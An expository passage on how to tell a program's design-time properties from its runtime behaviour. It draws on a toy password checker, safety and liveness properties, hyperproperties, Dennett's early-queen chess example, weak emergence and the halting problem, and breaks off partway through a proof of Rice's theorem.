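# Design-time properties and runtime behaviour: how to judge whether a behaviour belongs to a program

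## What exists before a program runs, what exists while it runs, and which of them a claim is about

A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine can carry out. Before it runs, it is a text, or a file that another program has made from that text. While it runs, it is a process, a series of steps that takes time, uses memory and depends on the input it receives. People use the word "program" for both, so "this program deletes old files" can mean two things, which need different kinds of evidence. It can mean that the text contains a delete instruction, or that old files disappear when somebody starts the program.

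A design-time property is one that a program has whether or not it has ever run, such as what its text contains or what its makers specified. Runtime behaviour is what happens in an actual run, given the inputs, the settings and the surrounding system. Knowing one is not enough to establish the other. For example, a program's text may contain a delete instruction that no run ever reaches. A program with no delete instruction in its text can also cause old files to be deleted, by starting a second program that deletes them.

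### From specification to run

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* presents the logician Giuseppe Primiero's series from the wish for a program to the running program: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code, execution. The entry illustrates the start of the series with a telephone app. The intention is to stop customers from receiving calls from call centres. The specification lists the requirements: keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every set number of days, check each incoming call against it, and block the call if its number is listed.

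The example from here on is a smaller program, a password checker intended to keep strangers out of an account. Suppose every password and every guess consists of exactly eight lowercase letters. The specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do, is to print "accepted" if the guess equals the stored password and "refused" otherwise. This determines the correct output for every guess, but not how the program should compute it.

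An algorithm defines the method. One algorithm that meets the specification compares the two words letter by letter from the left and stops at the first difference. Another that also meets it compares all eight letters every time and counts the mismatches.

Source code is the algorithm in a particular programming language, and it often contains things that neither the specification nor the algorithm mentions. In a simplified notation, with "secret" for the stored password, the checker could look like this:

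```
n := 8
read guess
if debug = on then print secret
i := 1
while i <= n and guess[i] = secret[i] do
    i := i + 1
if i > n then print "accepted" else print "refused"
```

The third line is left over from when the programmer was looking for mistakes and wanted to see the stored password. The programmer made it depend on a setting, "debug", that is normally off.

A compiler is a program that translates the source code into a compiled file of machine code, which a particular kind of processor can execute. The compiler chooses the processor instructions and their order, which strongly affects how long each step takes. The source code above does not specify these times. The same source code produces different compiled files for different kinds of processor, and each compiled file can run on many machines.

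When somebody starts the compiled file, the operating system loads it into memory and a process begins. The instructions no longer change, but the guess, the stored password and the debug setting can still differ from one start to the next. At each moment the process has a state, which consists of the values of its variables and the point it has reached. A run, or execution, is one complete course of the program from start to stop, or without end if it never stops. Each run has one guess, one stored password and one debug setting. Its execution path is the sequence of instructions it followed through the program's branches and loops. The program's execution space is the set of all runs it could have under the conditions in question. Most disputes about what a program "does" are about how that space relates to the few runs that anyone has seen.

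Some programs, such as the language models behind chatbots, keep most of what determines their behaviour in a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed during use. A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the text that a user or developer supplies as input is called the prompt. As the model processes a particular input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. The weights therefore correspond to a program's compiled file, and the activations to its state.

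### The text and the process

In *A Case against the GO TO Statement*, the typescript of a letter published in the *Communications of the ACM* in March 1968, Edsger Dijkstra remarked that a programmer's activity ends with the finished text, but its true subject is the process that the machine then carries out, and it is this process that has to satisfy the specification. He thought people are good at grasping static relations and rather bad at picturing processes that evolve in time, so he advised programmers to make the correspondence between the text, "spread out in text space", and the process, "spread out in time", as simple as they can.

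Dijkstra made the gap precise by asking what one would have to write down, after stopping a process at an arbitrary action, to run it again to exactly that point. For a plain list of instructions, with or without branches, a single place in the text is enough. If the program calls procedures (named pieces of code that it can use from several places), one needs a list of places, one for each call in progress. Loops also require a count, because the same line can run many times. In the password checker, identifying a moment takes both the line and the count, as in "at the line that increases i, for the third time". Dijkstra wrote the letter against the "go to" instruction, which lets a program jump to any line. He argued that free use of such jumps makes it terribly hard to find useful coordinates of this kind. One could still count every action since the start, but a reader would learn almost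 nothing from that number.

The coordinates matter because the value of a variable has a meaning only relative to the progress of the process. Dijkstra's example is a variable that counts people as they enter a room. Between the moment someone walks in and the moment the program adds one, the variable is one less than the number of people who have entered, which is correct at that point in the run. Similarly, in the checker, i equals 3 just before the third pair of letters is compared, when two letters have matched, and still equals 3 just after a successful comparison, when three have matched. A snapshot of memory showing i equal to 3 is therefore consistent with either count unless we also know when in the run it was taken.

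### A specification is a standard

Besides coming first in the series, the specification provides the standard without which a program could be neither correct nor wrong. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, explained this role with the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The definition is mathematical and refers to no program. It becomes a specification when somebody gives it authority over a program, such as one that computes the divisor by Euclid's method.

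The same definition can also serve as a theory of the program. Turner imagines a person who finds the program on a scrap of paper, does not know the language, runs the program on various inputs and conjectures that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition's content is unchanged, and so is the condition under which the program agrees with it. But if the two disagree, one revises the definition to fit the program, whereas one would repair the program if the definition were a specification.

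"The checker accepts only the right password" can be a requirement or a description. A single wrong acceptance makes the description false, but the requirement still stands, and the checker has failed to meet it. A reader who finds the sentence in a manual has to find out which it is before citing it as evidence, because a requirement is evidence of what somebody wanted and only indirectly of what the program does.

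A program's behaviour counts as misbehaviour only relative to a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the call-blocking app. Suppose the app starts to block people in the owner's address book. If a thing's function is simply whatever it has the physical capacity to do, the app has acquired a new function. We can call this a malfunction only by appealing to what designers or users intended. Intentions also separate a function from a side effect, such as the warmth of a telephone during a long call.

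Correctness is therefore always relative to something, and several of the stages can serve as the standard. The source code can be incorrect relative to the specification. The processor can be incorrect relative to the machine code, which acts as its specification. The specification can itself be incorrect relative to the intention, if it describes something other than what the customer wanted. In 1950 Alan Turing drew a related distinction between errors of functioning, in which a machine does not carry out its instructions, and errors of conclusion, in which it carries them out but still does not do its task. Turner acknowledges that his scheme is an idealization. Developers sometimes change the specification when the program falls short of it, because physics or cost rules the requirement out, or because talks with the client show that they had misunderstood the request. During those talks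 the specification is a theory of what the client wants, and it becomes a rule only later.

Turner points out that running a program to check its correctness also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. A mathematical proof can be about the program as an abstract object, but a test is about a physical device. The test is evidence about the program alone only if everything underneath the program is already known to work.

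### Fault, error and failure

"Bug" can refer to a mistake in the program's text, a corrupted value in memory, or a wrong answer on the screen. Engineers who build dependable systems distinguish between these. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers to its users departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

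Suppose the programmer had typed 7 instead of 8 in the first line of the checker. The fault is the wrong digit in the text. The error is the value 7 in the variable n, which is present from the start of every run. Yet nearly all runs end with the right answer. A guess with a mistake in the first seven letters still brings "refused", and the correct password still brings "accepted". The failure occurs only when a guess has the first seven letters right and the eighth wrong. For any stored password, there are 25 such guesses out of 26⁸, or about 209 billion. Someone watching the screen would probably never see the problem, but someone able to inspect the memory would find it in any run, and someone reading the text would find it without running the program.

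According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error leads to a failure depends on the system's structure and on what the system does next. A second, independent check behind the first would catch the wrongly accepted guess. In other programs, the bad value is overwritten before anything uses it. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant as long as it produces no error, so the leftover line that prints the stored password is dormant whenever the debug setting is off. They add that most faults remaining in large and complex software after development are elusive, because they are activated by rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that are hard to reproduce.

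The definition of a fault is wider than the examples so far, which have put the fault in the program's text, where one tends to look for it. A fault can also lie outside the system, in an operator's action or in a burst of radiation that flips a bit. If an administrator switches on the debug setting in a shop's live system and the password appears on the screen, the leftover line is an internal fault and the administrator's action is an external one. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "vulnerability" for an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" in the definition are a reminder that somebody has to decide which cause to name. The failure of one component is also a fault for the system that contains it. For example, a checker that accepts the wrong guess sends a false "accepted" to the bank's system, where it causes further damage.

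A service can also fail when the program meets its specification, because the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. The checker above, with the digit 8 in place and the debug setting off, answers every guess correctly but still reveals the password.

### Five meanings of "it reveals the password"

The claim that the checker reveals the password can mean at least five things, which differ in what they are about and in whether a single observation could refute them.

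| Meaning of "it reveals the password" | What the claim is about | Single observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains an instruction to print it | The source code | A complete reading that finds no such instruction; no run |
| Some run prints it | The execution space | None, unless the runs are few enough to try all |
| No run is safe: each one prints it | Every run, taken singly | One run that stops without printing it |
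| Typical runs print it | Runs, weighted by how often they occur in use | None |
| The running time varies with it | Runs in comparison with one another | None |

The claim about the text is a design-time claim, and it is true of the checker. Knowing this reveals little about the other four claims. If the manufacturer ships the program with the debug setting permanently off, the instruction is there but no run reaches it. A program without any such instruction can still print the password in a crash report that copies out the whole memory. The other four claims are about behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program does when run, not on how its text is written. One can often establish such a property from the text, but no general method does so for every program.

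### Bad things and good things

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal account of claims about single runs. It represents a run as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all of its runs are in the set.

A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, for example that no run prints the password. ("Safety" is a technical term here and does not refer to harm the program might cause.) Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in P. Once a run has printed the password, nothing it does later can undo that. A single finite observation can therefore refute a safety claim, and the observer can point to the step at which the violation happened. Runs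 without a violation prove the claim only if they cover the whole execution space.

A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. The simplest example is termination, and another is that every request eventually receives an answer. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to one in P. No finite part of a run can refute a liveness claim, because the good thing may still happen later.

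"Each run prints the password" has this form, even though printing the password is bad for the account's owner. The claim is easy to refute for the current checker, because the program stops and can't print anything afterwards. Suppose instead that the checker runs on a server and waits indefinitely for the next guess. Then even a year without the password on the screen doesn't refute "it will print the password eventually". Making such a claim testable requires a deadline, which changes the kind of claim. "It prints the password within a minute of starting" is a safety property, and we can refute it if the password hasn't appeared after sixty-one seconds.

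Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness. Total correctness usually means that a program stops with the right answer. It divides into partial correctness (if the program stops, the answer is right), which is safety, and termination, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs divides in this way. For any property P, let Q be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every run except those that are in Q but not in P. The runs in both Q and L are then exactly those in P. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have all its continuations in Q and none in P. Removing those continuations from Q would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the definition of Q.

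Dividing a requirement into safety and liveness helps a tester because a finite observation can refute the safety part, while the liveness part calls for an argument about the program. To prove safety, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, one shows that some quantity, such as n + 1 − i in the checker, decreases with each step and cannot decrease forever.

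### Claims that need more than one run

Suppose the debug setting is off and someone enters the guess "marinade". If the stored password is "marigold", the first four letters match, the fifth does not, and the checker stops after five comparisons. If the stored password is "lavender", it stops after one. The screen shows "refused" in both cases, but an outsider with a good enough clock can tell from the difference in time how many letters matched before the checker stopped, and can then work out the password from left to right. This takes at most 26 tries for each of the eight positions, or 208 in all, compared with up to 209 billion if every possible password had to be tried.

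Neither run contains a bad thing by itself, since five comparisons are harmless if every refusal takes five. The leak depends on how the runs relate to each other, and a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense cannot express it because such a property classifies runs one at a time. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced hyperproperties, which can express it. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a program has it if the program's entire set of runs is one of those sets. All the requirements on the flow of secret information that they examined were hyperproperties.

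Observational determinism requires that if two runs look the same at the start to a person without access to a secret, they look the same to that person throughout. Showing that a program violates it takes two finite runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if any violation can be shown with at most k finite runs. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1, observational determinism has k = 2, and k can be larger. For example, if a system splits a secret into k shares, each harmless on its own, and its runs must never together output all of them, showing a violation may take k runs.

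Any working password checker violates strict observational determinism, because the same guess brings "accepted" with one stored password and "refused" with another. That much dependence on the secret is the program's purpose. A more useful requirement is that the running time be the same for any two stored passwords that both lead to "refused". The version of the definition that Clarkson and Schneider give, after Zdancewic and Myers, treats two runs as alike if they differ only in how often a state repeats, or if one merely stops earlier, so it would count slow and fast refusals as the same. To catch the leak, the definition must include elapsed time in what the outsider sees. A proof that a program "does not leak" is relative to a list of things that an observer can see, so the program may still leak through something that isn't on the list.

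Clarkson and Schneider generalize an earlier construction that turns a comparison of runs into a claim about single runs. If two copies of the checker run side by side, with the same guess but different stored passwords, the pair can be treated as one larger program. The bad thing that can happen in a single run of the pair is that one copy has refused while the other is still comparing. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any k-safety requirement on a system reduces in this way to an ordinary safety requirement on k copies of it, so the usual methods of proof apply.

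Each stage from specification to run settles something that the one before left open, so fewer runs remain possible. Removing runs cannot violate a property that every single run had to satisfy, but it can violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system meets the requirement that they be independent of it. If an implementer then makes the system always output the secret bit, every run of the new system was already a possible run of the old one, but the new system reveals the secret every time. This cannot happen with requirements that a finite set of runs can refute, such as k-safety, because removing runs cannot create a violation of them. An auditor who has approved a design with some choices still open may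 therefore have to check it again once somebody has made them.

"Some run prints the password" is also a claim about the whole set of runs. Removing the only run that prints it would make the claim false, whereas removing a run cannot falsify a claim about each run individually. The claim is the negation of the safety claim "no run prints the password". One run that prints the password proves it, and quiet runs do not refute it, however many there are. Given one good example, it is therefore easier to show that a program can do something than to show that it cannot.

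Claims about typical runs are the hardest to pin down, and probably the most common. The closest example in Clarkson and Schneider is a service contract. "The mean response time in each run is under a second" applies to each run separately, so a single slow run makes it false. "The mean response time over all runs is under a second" can still be true if some runs are slow, provided they are rare. No finite set of observations refutes this second version, since further quick runs could always bring the mean down. Similarly, a thousand runs cannot settle whether "most runs print the password", even if all of them print it or none do.

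The claim that the checker typically reveals the password also requires a statement of how often each kind of run occurs, which none of the other four claims needs. Engineers call this the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that a program meets in use. The same compiled program typically prints the password on the developers' machines, where the debug setting is usually on, but not on the customers' machines, where it is off. The claim is therefore neither true nor false until somebody says whose use is meant. Once the profile is stated, a sample of runs drawn at random according to it can make the claim more or less probable.

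## Can a program have a tendency that no line of its code states?

The password checker tends to take longer to reject a guess when more of its opening letters are right, but no line of the source code mentions time. The code deals only with letters, a counter and a setting. Does such a tendency belong to the program? A version of this question came up before anyone had built a working computer.

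### What Lovelace claimed and how Turing replied

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose calculating machine that would take its instructions from punched cards. She warned against exaggerating its powers and denied that it could come up with anything of its own. She wrote, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, reads two claims into this sentence: that the machine is limited to tasks for which we can write the instructions, and that no such task is beyond it.

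Lovelace accepted that a person could give the engine orders without knowing the results. Her notes include a plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions in which each can be calculated from the earlier ones. Twenty-five operation cards are enough to compute as many of these numbers as one wants, because the engine can repeat the same group of cards for each new number. The engine can therefore compute the hundredth Bernoulli number even though it is not on any card. Lovelace also remarked that the engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out before, as long as we know the series of operations.

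Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered a variant of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never surprise us. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, explaining that he works out what to expect in a hurry. He might assume, for instance, that the voltage in one place equals the voltage in another, and forget the assumption by the time the experiment is over. He expected his critic to say that such surprises come from a creative act in his own mind and do the machine no credit. He replied that being surprised by a man or a book takes the same creative act.

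Turing also explained why people believe that machines cannot surprise us. He thought they assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all the fact's consequences at once. This assumption is often useful but false, and anyone who forgets that it is false will see no value in working out consequences.

Halpern thinks Turing treated Lovelace unfairly by suggesting that she had left room for machines that originate something. Halpern is probably right about what she meant, since Turing later paraphrased her as saying that the machine can only do what we tell it to do. Turing's reply about surprise is also limited. A surprise shows that somebody had not worked out what the instructions would lead to, but not that anything besides the instructions and the input produced the result. Lovelace's engine could surprise everyone, including its programmer, without originating anything.

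Turing gave an example of how little one may learn about a program from its outputs. He had set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these answers to predict the answer to an untried number. A person could predict it only with the program's text, by carrying out the instructions by hand.

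### Programmed, but only indirectly

Cook's *Demystifying artificial intelligence* restates Lovelace's view with a short modern example. The instruction `print(24*7)` makes a computer print 168, although nobody wrote `print(168)`. Cook says the programmer did program the computer to print 168, just not directly. When people report that a computer did something without being programmed to, he advises mentally adding the word "directly". On this view, artificial intelligence differs from the one-line example in how indirectly the programming produces the result.

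Halpern applies the same idea to military robots. If a robot kills someone, its program caused it to, whether or not the programmer intended this. A designer can put so many layers of processing between what a robot detects and what it does that nobody can foresee its behaviour in a particular situation. Halpern thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this that the robot is deciding what to do.

In its strongest form, the view is that the code, input and settings fully determine the output on a properly working machine. If the program uses random numbers, we can count them as part of the input. None of the examples below conflicts with this view. It's also a good working rule for engineers, because it means an unwelcome behaviour has a cause they can look for.

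"Somebody programmed it to do that, indirectly" is true of every output of every program. It fits a brilliant chess move as well as a blunder, so it doesn't help us predict which of them comes next. The remark that language models only predict tokens has the same weakness. To say what a particular program tends to do, we need a description that would be false of some other program.

The indirect view must also account for the input. Cook recalls a presentation at which vendors claimed that their software had "discovered" the equation of motion of a pendulum. The programmers had instructed it to find the best fit to the data from a set of functions that included sines and cosines. They supplied the method and the candidate functions, but the measurements determined which formula the software produced. Given measurements of a cooling cup of tea, the same code would have produced a different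 formula.

Some people also see a worry about free will in Lovelace's sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that if a machine's program determines what it does, the machine can't be the author of its acts. The entry replies that living organisms may be deterministic as well. We can leave that dispute open here, because even things without free will can have tendencies, such as a river's tendency to flood in spring.

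### The early queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." A player who brings out the queen, the most powerful piece, too soon usually loses time moving it away from attacks. Dennett found the remark useful for prediction, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet although the rival program had many levels of explicit representation, nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early".

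Dennett's wider theory distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock we haven't opened to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals and expect it to act rationally on them. We often take the intentional stance toward very simple devices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone holds dry ice next to a thermostat's sensor, and we say that the thermostat takes the room to be colder than it is and turns on the furnace by mistake.

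Somebody playing against a chess program can't trace its code during the game, but can expect it to capture an undefended piece. For a strong program, the intentional stance is often the only practical one. A general expectation of good play would not lead anyone to predict that the program will bring its queen out early. The design stance would not suggest it either, at least to someone who knew only what the parts of the program were for. The designer's remark about the queen made that prediction by attributing a particular mistaken opinion to the program.

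### Thirty-five users

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter describes a time-sharing system, a single computer that many people use at once from separate terminals. Its programmers told him that it handled up to about 35 users comfortably, but beyond that it slowed down so sharply that one might as well go home. Hofstadter joked that they should find where the operating system stored the number 35 and change it to 60, but the number wasn't stored anywhere.

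A simplified model, with invented figures, shows how a threshold can arise without anyone storing it. Suppose N people use the system. Each pauses for Z seconds after receiving a reply, and then enters a command that needs S seconds of the processor's time. Let R be the average wait for a reply. Each user's cycle of pausing and waiting then lasts Z + R seconds on average. In that time the processor has to serve one command from each of the N users, which takes N × S seconds. So Z + R must be at least N × S, and

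R ≥ N × S − Z.

The wait also cannot be shorter than S, the time that the command itself takes. With few users this second limit is the higher one, and adding a user need not slow anybody down. The first limit becomes the higher one as soon as N exceeds (Z + S) / S. If people pause for 17 seconds and a command takes half a second, this happens at 17.5 / 0.5 = 35 users. The average wait can still be half a second with 35 users, but it's at least 3 seconds with 40 and at least 13 seconds with 60. (Real systems can slow down more abruptly, for example if they run out of memory and have to keep moving data to and from a disk.)

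The threshold of 35 users isn't apparent from either the half second or the 17 seconds alone. The half second is the time each command takes, which depends on the code and the processor. The 17 seconds is how long users usually pause between commands, a habit that isn't stored anywhere in the computer. If they paused for only 8 seconds, the same code on the same machine would begin to struggle above 17 users. The programmers could not edit the threshold directly, but they could raise it to 69 by halving the time per command.

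### Information that a system uses without storing it

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked what it could mean for a chess system to have information about its queen that it doesn't represent. He first shifted the question from the program's text to the running system. The text of an imaginary program, CHESS, might contain nothing about the queen except a general rule to adopt, in circumstance C, the goal of deploying the piece with the highest current rating. If C usually arises early in the game, when the queen has the highest rating, the system will regularly construct the goal "deploy the queen" in its memory.

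Searching the source code would not reveal that goal, but inspecting the memory at the right moment would. Cummins thought this kind of accident very likely in practice, but too boring to be what Dennett had in mind. He therefore assumed that CHESS never constructs such a goal, and looked for other ways it could have the information.

One way a program can have such a tendency is through the order in which it does things. Suppose a program that looks for faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction "check the capacitors", the power supply must be in order, because the program could not have got this far otherwise. It may have no record of this in memory, and it doesn't need one. Cummins calls this control-implicit information and finds it in almost every program. For example, when the checker from the previous section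 reaches its last line with i equal to 6, the first five letters of the guess were right, though no variable records this as a fact about the guess.

A program could come to move its queen early in the same way. Suppose CHESS considers its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest, and looks at queen moves only if it has found no acceptable move with a lesser piece. Suppose also that the programmer designed the scoring of moves for the middle and end of the game, and made it reward aggression. Aggressive moves are hard to find in the opening, so the lesser pieces' moves score badly and CHESS soon turns to the queen. It then regularly chooses a queen move early in the game, although the order in which it considers pieces seems to guard against this and none of its goals is about bringing the queen out early.

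Information can also be domain-implicit, meaning that it lies partly in the surroundings. Cummins imagines writing directions from your house to his, using only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions do not state where he lives, and nobody could work it out from them and your address alone. If he also gave you directions to Paul's house, you couldn't tell whether he and Paul live in the same place without following both sets on the ground or on a detailed map. Yet if you followed the first set and arrived at the bus depot, you could rightly complain that he had given you wrong information.

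In a chess game, the opponent's play has the role that the streets have when someone follows directions. Suppose CHESS has poor tactics for gaining early control of the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them in similar ways, until CHESS can protect its knights only by moving its queen. The queen therefore comes out early in most games against them. If anything, this is the opponents' goal. Cummins nevertheless says the flaw is in the program, in the same sense that the location of his house is in the directions.

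Cummins's remaining case is an instruction that the system executes. Suppose the program contains the rule "if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen". A line of code now states the tendency, but Cummins still denies that CHESS believes it should deploy its queen early. CHESS represents the positions of the pieces and can use those representations as premises in its reasoning. It cannot use the rule as a premise. It simply executes the rule, as a rubber band "executes" the rule that it stretches when pulled. CHESS is disposed to deploy its queen early because the programmer believed that it should.

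Cummins argues that even if the computer also stores the program, perhaps on a disk, the stored program is data for the interpreter and not for CHESS. The interpreter is a separate system that reads the program and carries out its instructions. If engineers built CHESS directly into circuits, there would be no stored program, and CHESS would play in exactly the same way.

### Which attributions need an inner representation

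Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who took thinking to be computation over symbols in the head, resisted the lesson Dennett drew from the queen. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he proposed that someone has a belief or a desire if and only if they are related to a corresponding mental representation. According to Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), Fodor admitted that people attribute beliefs where there is no such representation, but he compared this to the everyday use of the word "water". People used to call many liquids water before chemists found that H₂O was responsible for the properties they cared about. Samples of H₂O are now the core cases, and the rest count as water only derivatively.

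On this account, the core cases of belief are inner states that have content and help to cause behaviour. Fodor accepted other attributions of belief but denied that they explain anything. Chandler quotes his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". For example, you probably believed a minute ago that 4,117 is odd, in the sense that you would have agreed if asked, but that belief explained nothing you did until you actually had the thought.

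For Fodor, the premises and goals a system works on have to be explicit, but the rules that take it from one thought to the next can be built into the machinery. Some rules have to be built in, because a system that had to look up every rule before applying it would also need a rule for applying the one it had looked up, and so on without end. Fodor can therefore accept that the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early may come from the way it processes positions, even if the program has no thought about doing so.

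There is good reason to insist on some such limit, because behaving in accordance with a rule is not enough for believing it. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but nobody thinks they know those laws.

Chandler tries to block this result differently, by appealing to function. He proposes that a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring that outcome about, but no inner state that represents the outcome as a goal. A fungus that strangles roundworms tacitly desires to kill them, but a planet has no such desire because its motion has no function. Chandler thinks the chess program likewise wants its queen out early, because its design serves that end. But Cummins describes the early queen as a side effect of rules the programmer wrote for other purposes, and by Chandler's own definition a side effect is not a desire. Two programs with identical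 code could then differ in what they "want" if only one of their programmers had intended the early queen.

The disagreement is mostly about the word "thinks". Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, recalled that W. V. Quine considered talk of beliefs and desires indispensable in daily life but still called it an "essentially dramatic idiom". Fodor and Cummins can deny that CHESS has a belief about its queen and still agree that it tends to bring the queen out early. The claim about its tendency describes typical runs, and its truth doesn't depend on which theory of belief is right.

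### Tendencies that one can find only by running the program

These examples leave open how a reader of the code could discover the tendency. A little algebra was enough for the time-sharing system, but some programs may have no such shortcut. Mark Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), called a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's small-scale rules and outside conditions but can be derived only by simulation. He meant that the system itself makes simulation necessary, so even a being with unlimited memory and speed would have to go through the steps.

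The standard illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The following diagram shows the pattern known as a glider, with # for a live cell:

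```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps the glider's original shape is back, one cell further down and one further to the right. The rule covers only a single cell and its neighbours, not shapes or movement, and no cell ever moves. Still, it is true that a glider travels one cell diagonally every four steps, and we can use this to predict where it will be. After 400 steps it will be 100 cells further down and 100 further to the right, provided it meets nothing on the way.

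This journey isn't a very good example of weak emergence. We have to work through the first four steps, but we can infer the rest because the rule is the same everywhere on the grid, so whatever happened once will happen again. The R-pentomino, a different arrangement of five live cells, fits the definition better. It grows into a large irregular mass, sends off several gliders and settles down only after 1,103 steps. Nobody knows how to get that number without carrying out the steps, although it would be hard to prove that no other way exists.

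Weak emergence is compatible with everything Lovelace and Cook maintain, because the rule and the starting pattern completely determine each step. It gives a precise form to the fallacy Turing described. A person can understand every line of a program and still have no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it.

### A working test

A program can have a tendency that its code does not state. The time-sharing system has a threshold of 35 although that number is not stored anywhere in it, and CHESS has a habit of moving its queen early although its code contains no advice about queens. The code still determined the early queen, just as the Game of Life's rule determines the glider's path without stating it.

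Failing to find a line that states a tendency doesn't show that the tendency exists, either. Anyone who watches ten games will notice similarities, many of them due to chance. So a claim about a tendency needs other evidence, and two questions help to find it.

A description of a program's tendency should predict runs that nobody has seen. The designer's remark about the queen passes this test if, in new games, the rival program brings its queen out early more often than other programs do. The description has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, for example "it moves its queen within the first ten moves in most games". It should also include its conditions, such as the strength of the opponents or the empty space in front of the glider.

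**What change to the code would remove the pattern?** For the checker, the answer is to switch to the algorithm that compares all eight letters every time, which accepts and refuses exactly the same guesses. The glider also depends on a detail of its rule. If a live cell needed exactly three live neighbours to survive, instead of two or three, the same five cells would die out by the fifth step. In the case of the chess program, the answer depends on how the early queen comes about:

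| Why the queen comes out early | What a reader finds in the source code | A change that would remove the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The running system constructs the goal | A general rule about the highest-rated piece | Exempt the queen from the rule in the opening |
| The search order and the scoring lead to queen moves | An order of pieces and a reward for aggression | Reward aggression less in the opening |
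| Good opponents force the queen out | Poor tactics for controlling the centre | Improve the tactics |
| The program orders it | An instruction to deploy the queen early | Delete the instruction |

The change has to be reasonably narrow. Deleting every line that allows the queen to move would also end the habit, but we would learn nothing about where the habit came from. A successful change shows that the habit depends on the altered lines, given the rest of the program and its surroundings, but those lines still don't state it. In the case of the forced queen, one could also end the habit by choosing weaker opponents and leaving the code alone. It would then be more accurate to say that the program has this tendency against strong opponents than to say that it has the tendency without qualification.

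The two questions can also make the dispute about "thinks" partly testable. If a system has the explicit goal of getting its queen out early and can plan towards its goals, it should work around obstacles, for example by moving a pawn that blocks the queen's usual way out or by finding another route. A system whose queen comes out because of its scoring rule will play whatever move scores best in the new position, whether or not that move helps free the queen. So "it thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts more than "its queen tends to come out early", and a few games from positions set up to block the queen could support the weaker description while counting against the stronger one.

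## Reading the code: what can be established without running it

Anyone who reads the password checker's seven lines can see that it prints the stored password when the debug setting is on. For nearly every question about behaviour, no tool can give the correct answer for all programs, though an auditor facing a million lines would like one. The proof starts from the simpler question of whether a program ever stops.

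### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

Suppose somebody claims to have a program H that can always determine correctly, from the text of any program and any input, whether that program would eventually stop on that input. We can use H to build another program, D, which takes a program's text as input. D first uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H's answer is yes, and stops if it is no.

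The halting problem is the question of whether a given program stops on a given input, and no program solves it in every case. Suppose a program H did. We could then write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it doesn't solve the halting problem in every case. This argument descends from one that Turing published in 1937.

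Henry Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem covers every non-trivial property that depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, including whether it gives one at all. For any such property, no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. "Prints the password whatever the guess is" depends only on outputs, but "contains a print instruction" does not, because two programs can agree on every input when only one of them contains the instruction.

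To prove this, suppose that somebody has a general test for such a property. Consider a program that never stops on any input, and assume for now that it lacks the property. Let Q be some program that has it. We want to know whether a program M stops on an input x, so we write a new program T:

```
read y
run M on x and discard the result
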